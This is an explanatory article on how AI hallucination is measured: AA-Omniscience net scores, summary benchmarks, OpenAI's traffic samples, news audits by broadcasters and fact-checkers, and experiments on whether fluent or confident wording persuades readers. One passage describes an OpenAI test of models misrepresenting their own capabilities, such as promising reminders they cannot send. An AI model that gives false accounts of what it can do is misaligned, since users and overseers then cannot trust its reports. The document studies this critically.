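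The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. It also changed the grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

The main result is a net score:

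net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. A guess raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, equivalent to a 50% threshold in the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed.

A program that declined every question would also score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but think it rarely matters, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

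Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the non-abstention rate:

non-abstention rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The denominator excludes right answers, so the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Multiplying the rate by those questions' share of the whole test gives how often the model is wrong overall.

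### From the non-abstention rate to wrong answers

The model with the 72.6% rate was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, which leaves 32.8 in every 100 that it did not. Multiplying by the rate gives the number of wrong answers:

wrong answers per 100 questions = 0.726 × 32.8 ≈ 24

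Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Out of every 100, it got about 67 right, 24 wrong and 2 partly right, and declined 7. About a quarter of the answers it gave were false, so reading "72.6% hallucination" as the share of its answers that were false would overstate that share nearly threefold.

The previous model, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a rate of 63.6%, which together give 22 wrong answers per 100. Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100, so both models have a net score of about 43.

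OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the same net score by answering fewer questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a non-abstention rate of 51% at Astra's highest effort setting, meaning that Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 51% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The leaderboard for the original test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, lists net scores of 43 and 44 at the next two settings down. If the rate was similar at all three settings, Astra answered about 62% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly.

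| Model | Right per 100 | Non-abstention rate | Wrong per 100 | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26% | 22 | −6 | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 48% | 31 | 5 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65 | 64% | 22 | 43 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 73% | 24 | 43 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 62 | 51% | about 19 | about 43 | about 23% |

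Astra and Fable 5.1 are tied only if a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.1's extra right answers are probably worth having for someone who checks every answer, but Astra is safer for someone who checks none.

The table also shows how a low rate can mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest non-abstention rate of any model in November 2025. It declined many questions, but it answered so few correctly that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. On a later board for the original test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Such a model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question.

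The rate can also get worse when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 9. Its rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it learns the answer to one of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 12/20, or 60%. Artificial Analysis includes both accuracy and the non-abstention rate in its overall Intelligence Index, with weights of 10% and 5%. In this example, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points to the index through accuracy and subtracts 0.14 through the rate, a net loss of about 0.04 points. The net score doesn't have this problem.

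Journalists have misreported these figures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but that figure covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Across the whole test, the model gave wrong answers about half as often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives GPT-5.1 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Those numbers imply a net score of about −10, but the same article lists GPT-5.1 among the four models with positive scores. Jackson and colleagues attribute the figures to GPT-5, an earlier model, which makes more sense.

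### A year of progress

When Artificial Analysis launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, thanks to an accuracy of 53%, although its non-abstention rate was 88%. On a later, undated Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 33. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and by September Astra had the highest score on the original questions, 44.

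Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so the model answers about 12 in 100 wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader a year earlier, got 36 in 100 right and 31 wrong.

The rise from 4.8 to 67 is a large improvement. Easier questions don't explain it, because most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original. Some of the apparent gain may come from how the questions were picked. If testers discard the questions that today's models get right, those models look worse than they otherwise would, and later models with different gaps look better by comparison. This effect is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

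Fable's progress came mainly from answering more questions correctly. Its net score and accuracy imply a non-abstention rate of roughly 57%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, so Fable 5.2 is, if anything, more likely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Its predecessor showed the same pattern. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Fable 5 ranked first on net score and accuracy but only 15th on non-abstention rate.

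By contrast, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the v1.1 board, at about 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations and better performance on multi-step tasks. Unlike the tiny models with low rates, Carbon also answers a good share of the questions. Voss reports that it is among the models with an accuracy of at least 45%. Its accuracy must be below about 66%, because otherwise its net score would put it in the top three, and those entries are all versions of Fable 5.2. Anywhere in that range, Carbon gives only about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer.

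It isn't clear how many right answers Carbon loses by being so cautious, because we don't know how it would have answered the questions it declined. But caution doesn't have to lower accuracy. Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. By the same calculation as before, wrong answers fell from about 39 per 100 questions to about 19.

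### Tests with a supplied text

AA-Omniscience measures open-domain hallucination. Other benchmarks give the model a text and check whether it sticks to it.

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching business documents, has run a leaderboard for summaries since November 2023. Each model is asked to summarise the same documents using only what they contain. Vectara's own detection model then compares every summary with its source, and the leaderboard gives the percentage of summaries that contain information the source doesn't support. It also shows how often each model declined to write a summary and how long its summaries were. These figures matter because a model could score well by refusing difficult documents or by copying out a sentence or two.

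The early documents were mostly short news articles, and leading models eventually had hallucination rates in the low single digits. In November 2025 Vectara switched to about 7,700 longer and more varied articles, including legal and medical ones. Several leading models then had rates above 10%, although the models had not changed. This is a good reason to check what a model was summarising before quoting its rate.

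Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, published in December 2024, uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens and a wider range of requests. Three judge models from different companies assess whether each response addresses the request and whether the document supports it. A short, evasive response fails if it doesn't address the request, even if everything in it is true. DeepMind uses several judges because a model may give higher scores to answers like its own. A year later, it expanded the benchmark into a suite that also covers recalled facts, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a score of about 69%.

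Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is a stricter test, in which models produce documents that a lawyer might write and judges check them against the source files. Work that contains even one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. By contrast, in the company's version of GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, the grader receives the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can check whether the answer includes the required points, but may miss a false detail that no criterion covers.

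A model's ranking can differ between tests. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led both AA-Omniscience and the FACTS suite, but it was among the models with a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's new documents. These results are compatible. A large model can score well on AA-Omniscience because it holds more facts, and Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rises with model size while the non-abstention rate does not follow size in the same way. Those extra facts don't help with summarizing a document, and they may make the summary less accurate if the model adds some that aren't in the document. A longer summary also gives the model more chances to make errors.

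In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), no model did best in every subject at launch. GPT-5.1 led on business questions, Grok 4 on health and the sciences, and Claude 4.1 Opus in the other three domains. A hospital that bought the overall winner would not have got the model that did best on health questions.

### What the scores leave out

The questions in these tests are harder than most of what people ask, so Fable 5.2's error rate in ordinary conversations could be much lower than the 12 wrong answers per 100 measured here. Jackson and colleagues warn that even their broad grouping of models into reliable and unreliable ones may not hold for easier or harder questions. Measuring error rates in everyday use requires samples of real traffic, such as the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI has examined.

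AA-Omniscience also tests models without search. Many chatbots look things up, so the test may exaggerate their errors about facts that are easy to find. It is still relevant to them, though. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well, and give the example of a question about "MCP", an abbreviation that a poorly informed model may expand wrongly before it searches. Search can also introduce errors, as it did with the April Fool's bees, and AA-Omniscience can't detect those.

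The grader can also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose theirs because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did, and they found that repeating the test ten times barely changed the scores. But repetition doesn't reveal mistakes the grader makes every time, or errors in the reference answers. These mistakes matter more as models improve. Carbon's results imply between 40 and 70 wrong answers out of 3,000. A grader that mislabelled one answer in a hundred would make 30 mistakes on the same test, enough to distort Carbon's figure badly while hardly affecting the figure for a model with 700 errors.

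Contamination, where test questions get into a model's training text, would make a model look better informed than it is. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions. When it launched v1.1, it compared 86 models on the public and private questions, and the average scores differed by only 0.2 points. That suggests the public questions are a fair sample, but it is weak evidence about contamination because the new public set had just come out. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public ones, deliberately or not.

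Claude Fable 5's score partly reflects the work of an older model. Anthropic sends some messages that its safety software flags to the older model, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with this arrangement switched on. The older model handled about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, many of them scientific questions from tests such as AA-Omniscience. The score is still a fair description of what a customer would get.

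None of these benchmarks includes users, so they measure how many false answers a model gives (*e* in the formula for expected harm) but not the share that readers catch (*c*). They penalize absurd and plausible false answers equally, although readers are far more likely to miss the plausible ones.

### Choosing a test for a product

Before releasing a chatbot, a company should choose tests that match what users will ask it to do. If the chatbot summarises contracts, it needs a closed-domain test with long legal documents, and a leaderboard for news summaries is a poor substitute. If it answers questions from memory, as a voice assistant without an internet connection might, AA-Omniscience is a better guide, preferably the results for the relevant domain. If it searches the web, the company has to test the model and the search engine together and include questions that the web doesn't answer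 well, so that abstaining is sometimes the right response.

The team should also test the product as customers will use it. Its instructions may encourage the model to be helpful and so discourage abstention, and even the effort setting can make a small difference, as it did to Astra's scores. A public leaderboard can help narrow the choice to a few models. After that, a few hundred questions from the product's own field, with specialist-checked answers, will probably be more informative than another leaderboard.

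Last, the team needs to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but a pharmacy can choose a different penalty. Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions in 100 right and 12 wrong, so with a penalty of k points it scores 79 − 12k. If Carbon's accuracy is at the bottom of its possible range, it gets 45 right and about 2.3 wrong, and scores 45 − 2.3k. Fable scores higher at a penalty of 1, by 67 to about 43, but Carbon scores higher at a penalty of 5, by about 33 to 19. Their scores are equal when k is about 3.5, or at a smaller penalty if Carbon's accuracy is above 45%. A film-recommendation service would reasonably choose Fable, while a service that answers questions about drug doses should probably choose Carbon and send the questions it declines to a pharmacist.

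## Audits of products in use

Testers chose the questions in AA-Omniscience because models find them hard, so its error rates don't show how often a chatbot misinforms people in ordinary use. Measuring that requires checking answers to the questions people really ask. Developers can do this directly because they have users' conversations. Outsiders have to write realistic questions, put them to the public product and check the answers. In 2025, OpenAI found a major false claim in about 5% of its newest model's answers, while journalists found a significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. These figures conflict much less than they seem to, because they measure different problems in different sets of answers.

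### OpenAI's samples of ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has the model under test answer prompts that are representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second model, which can search the web, then checks each answer for factual errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card reports both the claim error rate and the response error rate. If an answer about eviction makes eight claims and one of them, the deadline, is wrong, the claim error rate for that answer is 12.5%. The response error rate counts the whole answer as wrong, but only if the grading model considers the mistake major.

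When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results with web browsing switched on. It also gave the average number of correct claims per answer, which matters because a model can lower its error rate by saying less. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Claim error rate | Response error rate | Correct claims per answer | False claims per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
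| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 112 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 101 |

GPT-5-thinking made about 70% fewer false claims than its predecessor, o3, and only slightly fewer correct ones, so most of the improvement did not come from saying less. GPT-5-main improved less over its predecessor, GPT-4o, and became somewhat less informative.

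GPT-5-thinking's two rates are surprisingly almost equal, given that each answer contained about 7.5 claims. If the false claims had all been major and spread randomly across answers, about 29% of answers would have contained at least one. Most of the false claims must therefore have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same answers. Either would be fairly good news for users, because minor errors do less harm and readers have more chances to spot an error in an answer that contains several.

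Still, at a response error rate of 4.8%, someone who asks ten typical questions a day would get three or four answers a week with a major error.

### Why the figures don't form a series

OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a claim error rate of 0.8% and a response error rate of 5.8%. Compared with GPT-5-thinking's results in August, the claim error rate seems to have fallen by more than 80%, while the response error rate rose.

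However, the December results also included GPT-5 Thinking, whose claim error rate was now 1.1% instead of 4.5% and whose response error rate was 7.3% instead of 4.8%. OpenAI must have changed something in the test, such as the prompts, the grading model or the way it divided answers into claims. *GPT‑5.2*, a blog post by stephenvantran (2025), relays another figure from Mashable, an average hallucination rate of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The equivalent rate for GPT-5.2 was 10.9%, and it fell when browsing was on, so these averages probably describe models working without the web.

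GPT-5 Thinking has three published rates, roughly 5%, 7% and 17%, and each may be correct for its own test. Comparisons within one test are safer. In December, GPT-5.1 Thinking did worst, with major errors in 8.8% of its responses, and GPT-5.2 did best.

OpenAI described that improvement more modestly in the system card than in its launch post. In the system card, it wrote that GPT-5.2 was on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch post, it told customers that responses with errors were 30% less common. It added in a footnote that the model had used its maximum reasoning effort and a search tool, and that the models used to find errors could make mistakes themselves.

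By spring 2026, OpenAI was using different prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5*, his review of the system card, that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations. OpenAI later did the same with GPT-5.6 and Astra. Counting how often a new model repeats the flagged error favours that model, because an older model made the error.

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that, compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, it made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline. The reductions are substantial, and they include subjects where errors can do harm. As with GPT-4's gains, though, the percentages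 don't show the original error rate, so a patient can't tell how often the model is still wrong.

| Date | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | Representative traffic | 4.5% of claims; 4.8% of responses |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Representative traffic, in a changed test | 0.8% of claims; 5.8% of responses |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes prompts | 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant |
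| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Flagged conversations | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged conversations | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "Internal hallucination benchmark" | 4.2% |

OpenAI has kept sampling ordinary traffic for other purposes. In the GPT-5.6 card, it estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 of the model's turns in ChatGPT would break its harassment rules. The card's chapter on hallucinations has no equivalent estimate for major factual errors, which are probably hundreds of times more common. Flagged conversations are a sensible way to find hard cases, but users would learn much more if OpenAI also published an error rate for typical conversations.

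### Astra's changing rate

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. At 2:23 p.m. Eastern time, the page listed hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures were the same at 3:11 p.m., but by 5:20 p.m. they had become 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had changed them back.

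OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the post would give its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores had shifted around a launch, since these settings are typically still changing in the final days. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, pointing out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that a better score helps its marketing.

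Even an entirely innocent explanation for the revisions would be uncomfortable for OpenAI, because an error of a few percentage points is as large as the rate it published. Astra's lead over Sol is more secure, since Astra hallucinated 66% less often than Sol on the first set of figures and 79% less often on the second. Readers can probably use the test to tell which of the two models is better, but not whether Astra fails one time in 24 or one time in 50.

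Reuel and Hardy also complained that the system card gives barely any details about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. With 200 items, 4.2% would be about eight errors and 2% would be four, a difference that could easily be luck. With 5,000 items, the rates would mean 210 errors and 100, and the difference would need another explanation.

The benchmark may not measure ordinary factual errors. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it under alignment, and the only hallucination test described in the text looks for misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, such as promising to send a reminder when it can't. OpenAI also wrote that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which is close to the 2.9-fold drop on the benchmark, from 12.2% to 4.2%. That could be a coincidence, but I suspect it is the same test. The Next Web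 (2026) simply reported the drop as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate", which most readers would take to mean wrong answers to their questions.

Chen wants companies to report what has changed in a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI did something similar when it corrected Astra's health scores later that month, recording the date and the reason, a misconfigured evaluation, in the system card's change log.

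### Answers about the news

In early 2025, the BBC published an audit of chatbots' answers to questions about the news. More than half of the answers contained significant errors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*. About a fifth introduced factual mistakes, such as wrong dates or numbers. The chatbots altered or invented about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. Invented quotations are especially bad hallucinations because readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody has already checked the words.

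In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a larger version of an earlier study. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that the new study involved 22 media organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers from four assistants and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. TechSpot says chatbots are becoming more accurate, but the two studies' samples were too different for a precise comparison.

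Tech Brew (2025) gives the results for each assistant. The last column below is the share of answers with any significant problem minus the share with sourcing problems, which is the smallest share that could have had another kind of fault.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing issue | Other issue, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 4% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 12% |
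| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Gemini's very poor result comes largely from citing the wrong source or none. Those are serious faults in a news service, and they make errors harder to catch, but an answer without a source can still be true. The result therefore does not mean that Gemini gave false answers about the news three times out of four.

Some answers were plainly false, such as Perplexity's statement that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law does not regulate it. In their report on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and the BBC found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. That figure is less than half of the headline number, and it is the one to compare with OpenAI's response error rate.

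The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 came out, when ChatGPT's standard model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's own grader found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts. This is close to the journalists' 20%, though partly by luck, since their figure covers four assistants and only news questions. Still, the apparent gap between 5% and 45% arises mostly because the lower figure counts only false claims from a newer model, while the higher one counts every kind of fault in older models.

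The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because chatbots that summarise the news compete with them for readers. This is a reason to look closely at how they defined a "significant issue", but a weaker reason to doubt their examples, which anyone can check.

### Hoaxes, old footage and search summaries

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about the dubious images, videos and claims that its staff were investigating, and its fact-checkers graded the answers. In August 2026 it published a list of 39 major errors that ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini had made in five months of these checks (Full Fact, 2026).

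ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all described a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a video of an Indian community event in Blackburn as the notorious Handforth Parish Council meeting of 2020. Some mistakes persisted after Full Fact had published the correct answer. Chatbots can also misinform people by labelling real evidence as fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept describing real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

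Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors it found are not enough to calculate an error rate. The list is still good evidence that current products make such mistakes and that several can make the same one, which makes asking a second chatbot a weaker safeguard.

An earlier investigation, Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), applied the same approach to search. Staff took screenshots from misleading videos they had already debunked and searched for them with Google Lens, which lets people search with an image. The videos supposedly showed events such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the June 2025 Air India crash. For at least ten clips, Google's AI summary failed to identify the footage as misleading. The test is fairly demanding but reasonable, because people use image search to find out whether a picture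 is real and the correct answer was already online. The investigation gives no overall error rate either.

Every month NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how ten leading chatbots respond to false claims circulating online. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share in which the chatbot declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers giving chatbots access to the web and updating them to answer more prompts.

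If the remaining responses all corrected the false claim, correct responses rose from 51% to 65%, which made the chatbots more useful even as they became more misleading. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does, gives a net score of 33 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, so by that measure the extra answers slightly worsened the result. Search can introduce falsehoods on subjects where propagandists have filled the web with false pages, even though it is meant to ground answers in evidence.

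Asking a question once can also give a misleading result. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. An asylum seeker or a voter in Wales could easily miss such an error, because the answer would have been correct last year or in England.

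### Consumer rights

The British consumer group Which? tested AI tools on everyday questions about subjects such as money and travel. Perplexity scored highest and Meta AI lowest. ChatGPT had the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in the group's survey used it.

Many of the mistakes involved exceptions to a rule. According to Which?, Copilot wrongly told people that they are always entitled to a full refund when an airline cancels or delays a flight. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, but UK residents are exempt because they don't need a visa. The insurance error might cost a traveller a few pounds, while the refund error could cost her the whole fare if she abandons a delayed flight and expects the airline to pay.

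### Why outsiders find more errors

Even allowing for different definitions, outside audits usually find more errors than OpenAI's recent traffic samples. Much of the difference comes from the choice of topics. Ordinary traffic includes many easy questions, whereas auditors concentrate on politics, wars, legal rights and hoaxes, where they expect mistakes to be common or harmful. Traffic samples are useful for estimating how often ChatGPT errs overall, but audits are better at finding frequent errors on topics that few users ask about, such as voter registration.

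Auditors also favor questions about recent events, which are hard for models whose training ended months earlier. Search helps only if accurate reports are already online. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that its tests may overstate chatbots' accuracy, because most of the claims were old and performance on breaking news could be worse.

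Audits also differ in how they grade answers. Journalists penalise missing sources or context, while OpenAI's response error rate counts only major factual errors. OpenAI's grader checks answers against the web, so if a chatbot repeats a falsehood from a popular page, the grader may find the same page and accept the claim. A specialist in the subject is less likely to be fooled, but is far more expensive and can't read thousands of answers a week.

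Settings can matter as much as any of these. OpenAI measured its 30% improvement for GPT-5.2 with maximum reasoning effort and search, and many people use neither. The Astra launch post notes that OpenAI's test environment may give slightly different output from ChatGPT, and that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version in the post's tables. By the time outsiders have graded thousands of answers by hand, the company has often replaced the model.

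OpenAI's traffic samples are probably the better guide to ordinary conversations as a whole, because outsiders can't draw a representative sample. But nobody outside the company can check the prompts or the grading, and OpenAI has changed both the test and the prompts since August 2025. It would be better to let independent graders examine a random sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and repeat the same test every few months. Factual accuracy would be a good place for outside audits to start, and according to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that there is wide support for letting outside auditors inspect the companies' systems.

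Such an audit would still measure only the errors in the answers. OpenAI's grader scores what the model wrote, not what the user did next. The outside audits use testers who intend to check every answer, so they were unlikely to abandon a delayed flight or forward a fake photograph because of a false answer. Neither kind of audit can show whether anyone believed a false answer or acted on it.

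## Experiments on readers: does fluent falsehood persuade?

Researchers test whether people believe false answers by deliberately showing them some. They can also rewrite an answer in a different style while keeping its facts the same, which separates the effect of style from the effect of content.

A 2026 study at Radboud University, *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, compared fluent and curt chatbots, each with and without hallucinations. Most readers missed the errors, even though they had passed a knowledge quiz. They judged the fluent chatbot that hallucinated about as credible as the curt one that didn't.

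That result is worrying, but credibility ratings only measure opinion, and people may be more careful when they act than when they rate. A reader could also pass a quiz without knowing the particular fact the chatbot got wrong.

People often conflate three claims: that fluency raises trust, that confident wording raises reliance, and that expertise protects readers from being misled. The evidence is best for confident wording, reasonable for fluency, and poor for expertise.

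### Fluent and lengthy answers

Early studies found that people believed ChatGPT's errors but did not isolate what made the errors believable. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes research at Purdue University on ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. About 52% of the answers contained wrong information, and people tended to trust them anyway because they were polite and well written. They were also wordier than answers from human programmers. Because ChatGPT's answers were polite, well written and long all at once, the comparison can't show which of these qualities persuaded people.

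Si and colleagues (2024) studied people who used ChatGPT's explanations to check factual claims. According to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), these people worked faster than others who read Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall. But their accuracy fell when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. The overall average did not show this drop because gains from correct explanations offset it.

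Later experiments tested elements of an answer's style separately. For the most careful of them, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about.

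In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher probability about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained fairly useful information about the models' reliability, but very little of it reached the readers.

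The readers scored close to the 0.55 of Pandey and colleagues' classifier, which used only an answer's form. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the models and questions differed. Still, the readers could follow the argument in each explanation, and this seems to have helped them very little.

In the second experiment, 179 other people saw answers in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with no explanation. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

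Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that their data were 25 times more likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones than if they did not. This is strong evidence that length alone can persuade, but a Bayes factor does not measure how large the effect is.

Length is only one part of fluency, and the evidence on the other parts is weaker. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an online study of American adults who used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. They gave more credibility to answers with a positive tone and richer content, but this was a correlation in real conversations, where nobody controlled what ChatGPT wrote. Readers' own characteristics mattered more than the text, and people who accepted the scientific consensus, were younger or already knew ChatGPT found it more credible.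 *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was badly wrong, which is consistent with the Radboud study.

Fluency probably raises readers' trust. The experiments found effects in the same direction but used different definitions of fluency, so there is no good estimate of how much more readers trust a well-written error than a badly written one.

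### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded. An explanation could begin "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers paid attention to these opening words, and their confidence fell at each step down. The evidence for both drops was very strong, with Bayes factors above 100 for all three models.

One weakness is that when the researchers told a model to sound unsure, it often added reasons for doubt as well as changing the opening words. In an answer about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Readers may have lost confidence because of the bad argument as well as the hedge. The versions with no explanation avoid this problem because they differ only in the opening words.

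Lowering readers' confidence in an answer is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They had only the model's answer and their own knowledge, whereas in ordinary life they could have looked it up.

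Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked people to choose between relying on a model and looking the answer up. They recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language. For a question such as the capital of Kiribati, participants saw only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's", and never the answer. This is artificial, but it means only the wording could influence them.

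People relied on emphatic openings, such as "It's definitely", about 65% of the time on average. Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying that rate by the share of a model's emphatic answers that were wrong in a separate test.

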